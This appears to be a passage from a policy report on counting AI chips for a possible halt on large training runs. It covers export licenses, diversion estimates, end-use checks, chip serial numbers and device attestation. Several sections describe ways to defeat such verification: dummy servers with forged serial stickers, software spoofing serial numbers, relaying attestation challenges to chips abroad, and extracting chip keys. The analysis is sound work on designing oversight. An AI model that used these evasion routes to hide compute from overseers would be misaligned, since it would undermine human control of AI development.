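where S is the quantity of that product shipped. If US customers have received 300,000 of a chip, up to 150,000 may go to China and Macau.

This cap protects US customers' share of supply, so checking it takes only two totals, both of which a manufacturer can produce from its sales ledger. The result doesn't depend on which 150,000 chips went to China, which buildings they are in or whether they still work. If a buyer in China secretly passed 1,000 of them to another company, neither total would change.

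The cap on chip exports to China lets a census estimate a minimum for domestic sales, which license records otherwise omit. Because the cap limits a product's shipments to China to half of its US shipments, an exporter that has shipped 150,000 chips to China under it has in effect stated that at least 300,000 of the same product went to US users. The true number could be several times higher.

Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test a representative sample that it selects from a batch, rather than every chip. Sampling makes sense for checking performance. If the laboratory tests 100 randomly chosen chips out of 10,000 and all of them meet the specification, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the batch fail to meet it. But recording the serial numbers of those 100 chips would not identify the other 9,900.

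The security requirements cover the physical security of the hardware and how the ultimate consignee screens its customers to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. To judge physical security, BIS would need to know something about the building. A description of its locks and guards could help officials find the site, but they could not learn from it how many of the licensed chips are there.

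### The November 2026 rule

For Malaysia and the other four countries, the November rule requires a license for transfers within the country as well as shipments to it. Under US export rules, a transfer means a change in the end user or end use. If the cloud group in the imaginary sale sold 200 of its servers to another Malaysian company, it would need a license, and BIS would have a record of the new holder. Moving the same servers to its own second data center would not count as a transfer, so the license file would not change.

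If an American company such as Microsoft had bought the 1,250 servers for a data center in Johor, the server maker could have filed reports instead of applying for a license. This exclusion from the license requirement also covers buyers with a US parent company. Morrison Foerster points out that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report, so the seller files the reports rather than the company that will run the chips.

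These reports may cover more chips than the licenses do. The five companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power are all headquartered in the US, so many of the chips they install in these countries could enter under the exclusion.

BIS's summary of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements" and doesn't list what a report must contain. BIS has a separate web page for submitting the reports. How useful they are for a census depends on how detailed they are. A report that 10,000 H200s went to Microsoft in Malaysia would only add to a national total, while one that also gave a street address and serial numbers would fill several of the census's fields.

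BIS is well placed to ask for such details because an exporter that does not report loses the exclusion and has to apply for a license, which takes longer and may fail. Sellers would probably accept much extra paperwork to avoid that. The rule could also still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule's controls on remote access could produce records about chips companies have already installed. BIS gives data centers 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a license to keep supplying large amounts of computing power to existing customers from China or another country the controls cover. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

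The same applies when a data center takes on such customers later. Morrison Foerster notes that the operator may then need a license even if it had no part in the original export.

These applications avoid the timing problem of ordinary ones. The chips are already installed, so the operator knows the address and can read off the serial numbers. BIS could ask for both without waiting for the chips to be made or delivered. The resulting list would still omit most of the world's data centers, because it would include only those with customers from the countries concerned.

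### Census fields in each document

The table compares the fields of a halt census with the standard contents of each document. It leaves out details that an exporter volunteers or that BIS requests in a particular case.

| Census field | Application | License | Export filing | January 2026 certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator of each site | Partly: consignee and end user | Partly: the same parties | Partly: consignee only | Blank |
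| Total chips by owner | Partly: an estimate of future shipments | Partly: an upper limit | Partly: departures from the United States | Blank |
| Site address | Partly: addresses of companies | Partly: the same addresses | Partly: consignee's address | Blank |
| Chip model and count at each site | Partly: model and count, but no site | Partly: model and count, but no site | Partly: quantity and description, but no site | Blank |
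| Status of each chip | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Grouping of chips into clusters | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Interconnect speed | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Identifier of each chip | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Total manufactured, by model | Blank | Blank | Blank | Partly: a minimum for US shipments |

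## From a licensed quantity to chips installed in a building

After BIS authorizes a quantity of chips, the exporter ships some of it, the buyer takes delivery, technicians install the chips in racks, and an operator switches them on. Some chips drop out at each stage, and others arrive from outside the license. For one company on census day, this equation links the license to the stock:

H = A − U − T + G − L − R

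H is the number of chips the company holds. The table explains the other terms and shows how much a government could learn about each from licenses and export filings.

| Term | Meaning | Supplied by license records |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chips authorized | Yes |
| U | Authorized but not shipped | Partly: the licensed quantity minus departures from the United States |
| T | Shipped but not delivered | No, only departure dates |
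| G | Gained outside the license: older stock, purchases from other companies, replacements | Partly: purchases that needed their own license |
| L | Left the company: resold, re-exported, smuggled out or returned for repair | Partly: resales and re-exports that needed a license |
| R | Retired and scrapped | No |

A second equation divides the company's chips among places:

H = I₁ + I₂ + … + W

Each I is the number of chips installed at one site, and W is the number in warehouses, including spares. The number operating at a site is I minus the number of chips that are broken or switched off. License records do not include any of these figures.

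Treating A as the stock usually gives a total that is too high, because U, T, L and R all reduce the real number, while G increases it. In a national total these errors can partly cancel, so the total may look plausible even if the figure for almost every company is wrong.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A license authorizes 10,000 chips for a cloud company and gives the address of its head office. By census day the exporter has shipped 7,200 chips in 100 racks of 72, and all of them have arrived. The company had no chips before and has lost none since, so

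H = 10,000 − 2,800 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 7,200.

| Place | Racks | Chips there | Chips according to the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Site A | 50 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Site B | 40 | 2,880 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 10 | 720 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 7,200 | 10,000 |

The license total overstates the stock by 2,800 chips, or 39 percent, and the license gives the wrong address for the entire stock. Export filings would correct the total to 7,200 but not the address, because they name the same consignee as the license.

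Some of the authorized chips may never ship. If the company buys only full racks, it can buy at most 138, or 9,936 chips, and the last 64 chips of the authorization will go unused. The other 2,736 unshipped chips could arrive at any time or not at all.

Nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how large U is for the chips that BIS has approved for China. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 75,000 chips for Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the documents do not confirm any deliveries.

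The ten racks in the warehouse are easy to overlook because they draw no power. Inspectors who visited only the two data centers would count 6,480 chips and miss the 720 in the warehouse. If those are B200s, they are equivalent to more than 1,600 H100s and could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days once someone connected them.

Installed chips may also be idle. If a cooling fault has shut down three of site B's racks, 216 of its 2,880 chips are off. An official who estimated the chip count from the building's electricity use would miss them, although the company could run them again after a repair.

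### Mixed units and double entries

The company's stock could appear in the records as 100 racks, 3,600 GB200 modules, 7,200 chips or 14,400 dies. All four are correct, but they cause trouble when someone adds them up. Suppose one freight agent files 60 of the racks as "60" and another files the remaining 40 as 1,440 modules. The total comes to 1,500 units, which is not a count of anything. To recover the chips, officials need to know how many each unit contains:

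60 × 72 + 1,440 × 2 = 7,200.

Officials can count the same chips twice when the chips are re-exported. Suppose a server factory in Malaysia receives 8,000 chips under one license, builds them into 1,000 servers and sends the servers to Thailand under another. An official who converts the servers to chips and adds the two licenses gets 16,000, but there are only 8,000 chips, all of them in Thailand. To avoid the error, the official has to subtract the second shipment from Malaysia's total, which requires knowing that the servers contain the chips from the first license. Without serial numbers, officials can only guess this from dates and quantities.

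Customs records are not conclusive, because two countries can record the same trade very differently. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $250,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 12,800 servers, or about 102,000 chips. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. However, ordinary differences in how customs services classify and value goods may explain some of it, and not every server contains AI chips.

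Careful analysts with no reason to hide anything also double count chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to its dataset of chip owners. The dataset had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips separately without properly subtracting them from the "Other" group, which added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 percent, to the world total.

### Repairs, retirement and moves

A company's stock of chips keeps changing after delivery, while the license stays the same. Suppose 2 percent of the 7,200 chips fail within a year (an invented rate) and the maker sends 144 replacements. The export filings now add up to 7,344 chips, of which 7,200 work. The broken chips belong under L if the company returned them and under R if it scrapped them. If it kept them, it holds 7,344 chips, and all of them, including the broken ones, would count as working under Scher and colleagues' rules.

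When one chip in a two-chip GB200 module fails, a technician who replaces the whole module also removes a working chip. If the 144 failures were all in different modules, 288 new chips would come in and 144 working ones would leave for a repair depot, so a census would have to include the depot.

Spare chips are part of the stock but don't increase what a data center can do today. If the company keeps 1 percent of its chips as spares, it has 72, enough to fill one more rack. Spares probably matter little at a company this size, but at the same rate a cloud company with a million chips would have 10,000.

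Retirement makes old records worse over time. If sales of computing power had always grown at their recent rate of 2.5 times a year, chips more than five years old would account for

1 ÷ 2.5⁵ ≈ 1 percent

of all the computing power ever sold. That sounds negligible, but worldwide it comes to 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 630,000 chips if they are A100s. Some of these chips are scrap, and others are still running or have gone to a second owner. Officials cannot tell which from a license, so they should not assume that old chips have disappeared.

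A resale should produce two matching entries, one under L for the seller and one under G for the buyer. If only the buyer reports the sale, both companies appear to hold the chips, and if only the seller reports it, neither does. The November 2026 rule should help in Malaysia and the other four countries, but resales in most other places leave no license record.

Moves between a company's own sites never change H, but they can cause errors in a count that takes several days, even when the company has no intent to deceive. Suppose inspectors count 50 racks at site A on Monday. On Tuesday the company moves ten of those racks to site B, where the inspectors count 50 racks on Wednesday. With the ten other racks in the warehouse, their total is 110, but the company owns only 100. If they had counted site B on Monday and site A on Wednesday, they would have found 40 racks at each and missed the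 ten that moved, for a total of 90 including the warehouse. Banning moves during the count would prevent both errors.

### Why the consignee's address is often not the data center

Chip designers often sell to other companies in the trade rather than to end users. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a chip passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user. A record made at any of these stages may list an address where the chip spent only a few days.

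A server maker's address is usually a factory. Chips arrive there loose or on modules and leave inside servers, so a delivery record for 8,000 chips may list a building that no longer holds any of them. A distributor's address is an office or a warehouse. Distributors buy chips to resell and may not have customers for all of them when the chips leave the exporter, so nobody could have entered the right data center for the unsold chips on the form.

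A leasing company may own thousands of chips that it has never handled, because it buys the racks and rents them to a cloud company, which puts them in its building. The leasing company probably keeps a good record of where they are, since it will want them back if the customer stops paying. Its contracts could be more useful for a census than the export license.

Many data centers belong to landlords who provide space, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own racks. A single street address can therefore hold the chips of a dozen companies, each of which may also rent space in a dozen other buildings. A census that surveys both landlords and tenants may count the same chips twice. One that surveys only landlords will get good figures for power but poor ones for chips, because landlords have little reason to know what is inside their tenants' servers.

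Chip companies could collect better addresses at the time of sale. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) summarizes proposals from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The companies would verify customers' addresses, ask where and how customers plan to use the chips, forbid resale by contract and regularly audit distributors' sales data. The audits would be especially useful for a census, because a distributor's sales data link the chips it received to the companies that bought them.

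A record of the buyer alone may not show whether that buyer can use the chips, as in the criminal case over servers made by the US company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a conspiracy to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. According to the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the purchasing company did not have the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI puts the shipments at about 80,000 chips, which would need on the order of 100 megawatts. A sales record with the buyer's name and address would have looked complete, but the mismatch would have been hard to overlook if the seller had also had to record the data center and its power supply.

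In another case the gap is between imports and installed chips. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported hardware with at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own catalog of the company's servers and racks included about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in transit, in a warehouse, resold or smuggled out, and the two totals aren't enough to tell which. Epoch AI therefore allows that anywhere from none to all of them went to China.

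Government investigators also needed the seller's records. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore in June 2025, but the disputed chips were installed in data centers in Malaysia.

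An accurate import record can also become outdated within a week. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that smuggled chips usually enter a third country legally before a distributor or shell company re-exports them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Its register would need an entry for each chip, since a sale may split one shipment among several buyers.

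### Malaysia's request for a list of importers

A country with many AI chips may know less about them than the companies that sold them. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for the names of firms importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He wants the list to include data center operators too, so that Malaysia can add them to its own registry and track whether the equipment later leaves the country.

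Twelve days after the new US license rule, Malaysia asked the US which firms were importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of chip customers.

Malaysia has a list of data center sites. In November the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of the US requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government therefore knows where many chips could be, but not who bought them. US records name the buyers but often omit the sites. If the two governments combined their lists, Malaysia could ask each importer which of the 117 projects received its chips.

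BIS could not produce the full list from its license files, because most sales to Malaysia before 19 November needed no license and buyers with US headquarters are still exempt. To name the earlier importers, US officials would need export filings, which are incomplete, or the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, which are probably the best source for older chips.

Malaysia would also need quantities, since with a name alone it could only ask each firm how many chips it had.

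Some names may also hide the real owner. In an October 2025 letter, US Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the ownership of its many new data center companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). A census would have the same problem. If five companies each failed to declare 200 H100s, they would look harmless until someone found that they had the same owner.

### Estimates of diverted chips

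Diverted chips are part of L, and nobody reports them, so researchers have tried to estimate how many reached China. Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The source is probably Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000, although another published estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents would also fit.

Epoch AI estimates the number in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Its researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or missing. They reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

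The second adjustment, for undetected diversion, matters most. Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent. If the known cases amounted to 100,000 chips, the true number would be 1 million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI based the median partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that investigators can detect chip smuggling more easily than they can intercept it, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

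The other estimate starts from resale inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with annual sales of about 200 chips for a small seller and up to 12,000 for a large one. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, and scales up the result to include the rest.

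Because every input is uncertain, the estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values and records the spread of results. The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the resale method about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but less than if the methods were independent, because both use some of the same cases.

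CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated the number for 2024 alone. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of separate cards averaged about 400. Together, the listings implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. For instance, two sellers might advertise the same servers.

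The table gives the estimates from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made the other 2025 estimate, building on the one by CNAS.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
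| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1,300,000) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are closer in chips than in H100-equivalents because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The number of chips is more useful to an inspector looking for them, and the number of H100-equivalents is more useful for calculating how quickly they could train an AI model.

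These estimates are good enough to show that smuggling is a large part of the problem. At the median, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. But the estimates are much too rough to give a value for L in the equation, because their 90 percent range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 4,000 times the number needed for a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations. They also don't show where the chips are.

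If officials add smuggled chips to China's total in a census, they would also need to subtract them from the totals of the countries that first imported them. A smuggled chip may still be in the records of the Malaysian or Singaporean company that imported it, so adding 660,000 H100-equivalents to China's total without this subtraction could count the same chips in two countries.

### What end-use checks add

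End-use checks are the only part of the license system in which an official goes to look at the goods. BIS makes two kinds. Before export, it uses a pre-license check to test whether the end user is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the end user after export to confirm that the goods are there and in proper use. For a census, this visit provides an actual observation of I, the number of chips installed at a site, but only for the goods under review and only for that day.

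The officer's report leads to one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is complying with the license and the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find the goods.

Unverified results are common. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so about one check in seven failed to establish what had happened to the goods.

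The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its annual report. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check, so for most applications no official visited the buyer's address before approval. These figures cover all controlled goods, from machine tools to chemicals, and the report does not give a separate number for AI chips.

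BIS checks a tiny share of exports, even to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 1,786,369 exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year and 174 post-shipment verifications, or about one for every 10,300 exports. BIS chooses shipments that look risky, so a large order of AI chips should be more likely to be checked. But in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, says BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

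Staffing explains much of this. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates make about 88 percent of the checks, and BIS had only 11 of them in 2025, according to a bill posted on congress.wiki. At the 2025 rate, each officer would have made almost 150 checks a year, or about three a week, often in several countries. IAPS notes that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries where BIS now sees a high risk of diversion.

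The number of officers may be rising. The bill would place at least 20 abroad, according to a summary at congress.wiki (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress raised the BIS budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026. BIS describes a major increase in enforcement staff in 2026. The whole bureau had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

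Adding officers would not be enough to fix the records. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong from five fiscal years, it found 99 still open in the BIS database. Staff had not carried out 23 of them and had not closed the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, because the database cannot alert them to overdue cases. If a census were updated every 90 days, a result delayed by a year would miss four updates.

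BIS agreed to improve its monitoring but disputed the finding that its enforcement had been inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that checks are still the main way BIS verifies that goods have not been diverted. Both points seem fair. BIS also uses trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures. Since stopping every smuggler would be impossible, Tavenner describes the aim as disrupting large smuggling rings, which a bureau can do well without knowing where most chips are.

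A census would also need a different way of choosing which shipments to check. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, without a common method. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. None formally assessed the risks in their region. Because officials don't know how the checked shipments differ from the rest, they can't use the share of bad results to estimate how many chips are missing elsewhere.

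A check of one shipment also leaves the rest of the building uncounted. In the invented example, an officer verifying a shipment of 20 racks might go to site A, see 50 racks and confirm that 20 match the order. The officer would learn nothing about site B or the warehouse. Without serial numbers, the company could show the same 20 racks to another officer verifying a different shipment.

Counting whole buildings would take far more visits than BIS makes now. If all 117 of Malaysia's approved data center projects are built, visiting each one every 90 days would take about 470 visits a year, a quarter of the number of checks BIS made worldwide in 2025. Each visit would also take longer because the officer would have to count every rack.

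## How an individual chip is identified

A company can show the same 20 racks to two officers if neither can tell the racks apart. Serial numbers would prevent this, but in a data center the chip, its board, its server and its rack each have their own. Different companies assign these numbers, and a repair can change one without changing the others. Whoever designs a serial-level inventory has to decide which number to use to identify the chip.

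### The layers of identifiers

Chip companies usually mark the top of a package with a model code, a batch code and sometimes a small square bar code. The marks stay with the package for life, but in a finished server a heat sink normally covers them. To read one, a technician has to shut down the server, take off the heat sink and wipe away the thermal paste. This is impractical for 10,000 chips, so package marks are useful mainly in laboratories and repair shops.

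A chip designer can also fix a number in the silicon, typically by burning out microscopic fuses during factory testing. Only software can read such a number. Nvidia's program for this is nvidia-smi, and its manual describes two numbers that belong to the chip itself, which Nvidia calls a GPU (graphics processing unit). The GPU UUID (universally unique identifier) never changes and does not appear on any label. The PDI ("per device identifier") is a 64-bit number that Nvidia also guarantees to be unique.

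Nvidia also gives each board a serial number. Nvidia's guide to finding the number (2023) shows a sticker with a bar code on the rear plate of an H100 card. Software reports the same number, so an inspector can compare it with the sticker.

This serial number may not identify a single chip, because several GPUs on one board can share it. Nvidia therefore advises users to refer to a GPU by its UUID or its PCI bus ID. The UUID is better for a census, because the bus ID is the chip's electronic address inside the server and can change when someone adds or moves a card. Every chip of a given model has the same part number, so part numbers can't identify individual chips.

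Operators can collect GPU serial numbers without opening a server. A single nvidia-smi command lists the serial number of every GPU in the server. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, which can often report the serial numbers even if the main operating system isn't running. One script could query all 1,250 servers in the imaginary Malaysian sale through Redfish, a standard interface to these controllers. But Nvidia notes that some servers have no such controller, and that some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

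A script also has to read the right field. In Nvidia's sample output from Redfish, the number 0321719078904 appears both for a baseboard, which carries several GPUs, and for one GPU module. The number may be a placeholder, but a script that read the baseboard field instead of the GPU field could record one entry for eight GPUs.

The server maker assigns the server's serial number, and the company that assembles a rack usually numbers the rack. Inspectors can read both numbers from the outside in seconds. For some systems, nvidia-smi also reports each GPU's slot and tray and the serial number of its chassis, which helps an inspector find a particular chip. Other identifiers show which chips share a network.

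The table shows what happens to each identifier in two kinds of repair. In the first, a technician replaces a faulty module with a new one. In the second, a workshop moves a working chip to a new board and returns it to the same server.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | How people read it | After a module swap | After a move to a new board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the package | Chip designer or packaging company | By eye, under the heat sink | New | Same |
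| UUID and PDI | Chip designer | With software | New | Same |
| Board or module serial number | Board maker, often Nvidia | From a sticker or with software | New | New |
| Bus ID | The server's own software | With software | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Server serial number | Server maker | From a label or the management controller | Same | Same |
| Rack serial number | Rack assembler | From a label | Same | Same |

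An inventory of server serial numbers would miss chip swaps, because a server keeps its number even if technicians replace all eight of its chips. In an inventory of board serial numbers, a chip moved to a new board would look like one chip disappearing and another arriving. Only the package mark and the numbers in the silicon stay with the chip, and only the silicon numbers are practical to read.

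Some repairs change no identifiers. Nvidia can repair faulty memory channels in place on certain GPUs of the H100's generation, a capability it introduced partly to reduce unnecessary returns.

AMD's Linux driver also reports a unique ID that stays with the GPU when someone moves it to another machine. On some server products, the driver reports a separate serial number too, which it reads from a memory chip on the board. A census could therefore record a chip ID and a board serial number for both makers, but it would also need to record the maker, because each company numbers only its own products.

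### What counts as one chip

An inventory by serial number can still give several totals for the same equipment. Suppose a company owns 800 H100s in eight-chip servers, 720 B200s in ten 72-chip racks, and 80 MI325Xs in eight-chip servers. Each rack has 18 flat servers called trays, and each tray holds two GB200 modules with two B200s each.

| Unit | H100 | B200 | MI325X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
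| Computing dies | 800 | 1,440 | 640 | 2,880 |
| Packages | 800 | 720 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Modules | 800 | 360 | 80 | 1,240 |
| Servers or trays | 100 | 180 | 10 | 290 |
| Devices in software, at the finest division | 5,600 | 5,040 | 640 | 11,280 |

The count in the last row is so high because operators can divide a chip among several users. Nvidia's software can split an H100 or B200 into as many as seven parts, each with its own identifier. AMD's software can present the eight dies of an MI325X as eight devices. A script that counted every device could report 11,280 "GPUs" at a company that had bought 1,600 chips.

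Counting modules causes the opposite problem. If the company declared 1,600 chips and an inspector found 1,240 module numbers, 360 chips would seem to be missing. That exceeds the tolerance of 325, so the inspector would have to treat it as a possible violation, even though the only mistake was counting modules instead of chips.

An inventory should have one entry per package, listed under the chip's own number. Software treats the two dies of a B200 as one GPU with one UUID, and nobody can remove one die and use it elsewhere. The module's serial number should go in a second column, because technicians usually replace the whole module. Officials can then close both entries at once when a two-chip module leaves for repair. The inventory can omit the number of dies, since the chip model determines it.

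### The 2026 server case

The Super Micro case illustrates how little a printed serial number proves. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Attorney's Office in New York alleges that three men linked to the company and their co-conspirators diverted many servers to China. The servers were part of a $2.5 billion purchase by a Southeast Asian company, and at least $510 million worth were diverted in a few weeks of spring 2025, according to prosecutors. At $250,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million corresponds to about 16,000 chips, roughly 50 times what a hidden run would need.

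According to prosecutors, the conspirators hid the diversion by filling a warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that didn't work. The manufacturer audited the warehouse in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, two of the conspirators allegedly put labels and serial number stickers on some of the same replicas and their boxes.

One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

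Checking a list of serial numbers only against stickers would not have exposed such a scheme if the stickers had the right numbers. The scheme depended on inspectors not switching the servers on, because a replica that doesn't work can't output a serial number.

Reading the numbers electronically would have exposed these replicas, but perhaps not better ones. The operator controls the software on its servers and could alter it to report any number an inspector expected. A cheap computer in a convincing case could do the same. A serial number is not secret, so anyone who has seen it can repeat it. To rule out copies, an inspector needs a test that only the real chip can pass.

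### How device attestation works

Device attestation is such a test. The chip proves its identity by using a secret number, its private key, without revealing it. A matching public key, which anyone may see, lets others check the result. In symbols,

s = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, s) = valid or invalid.

Here s is the signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one, and changing even one digit of the message makes it invalid. For Nvidia's chips, the procedure has these steps:

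1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into the chip. No software, firmware or host computer ever sees the key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
3. When the chip starts up, it creates a second pair of keys for signing reports and uses its built-in key to sign the new public key. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, describes this step for the H100's generation.
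4. The inspector sends a challenge called a nonce, a long random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip writes a report containing the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the report key.
6. The inspector follows the certificates from the report key through the built-in key to Nvidia, and asks Nvidia's online service whether it has revoked any of them.
7. The inspector checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for genuine firmware. In Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, these are called "golden" measurements.

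The nonce keeps a company from reusing an old reply. If the company recorded a chip's reply on Sunday and shipped the chip abroad on Monday, an inspector who arrived on Tuesday would send a new nonce, and the recording would contain the old one. The replicas in the New York case would have failed at step 5, even with perfect labels and altered software, because they had no private key.

### What a valid reply proves

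A valid reply proves that a particular genuine chip answered after the inspector sent the challenge. Matching that chip to an inventory may take another step. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields that its checking software returns. Version 1.0 included the UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 have a "Universal Entity Id" and no field for the UUID or the board's serial number. Officials would need a table that links these numbers, which they could build by having operators record all of them when installing a chip.

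None of the fields gives a location. If the real chip were in another country, a computer in the warehouse could forward the nonce to it over the internet and pass its signed reply to the inspector, and every check would succeed. Ping-based location verification tries to detect this by timing the replies, and an inspector on site can make it harder by disconnecting the server from outside networks first.

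The reply doesn't show what the chip is computing either. The measurements cover firmware and settings, not the programs a customer starts later, such as a training run. Nvidia notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a chip could pass and then join a forbidden run. Attestation also can't reveal undeclared chips, because a chip replies only when someone challenges it.

A halt would also demand more of Nvidia's system than its intended use, confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) treats "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. In a halt, however, the suspect could be the chips' owner, who might have a laboratory and months to extract a key.

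A key stolen from one chip would do limited damage. Its holder could build many devices that answered as that chip, but an inspector who challenged two of them would get the same identity twice. To cover for 325 missing chips, a violator would have to extract 325 different keys. Nvidia's signing keys are a much greater risk, because a thief could use them to certify any number of chips that don't exist.

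Both sides in a halt would have to trust the chip's maker too. China might doubt certificates from an American company, and the United States might doubt those from a Chinese one. Outside experts can test only part of Nvidia's system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that system, reports that proprietary technology and a lack of public specifications hinder a full check.

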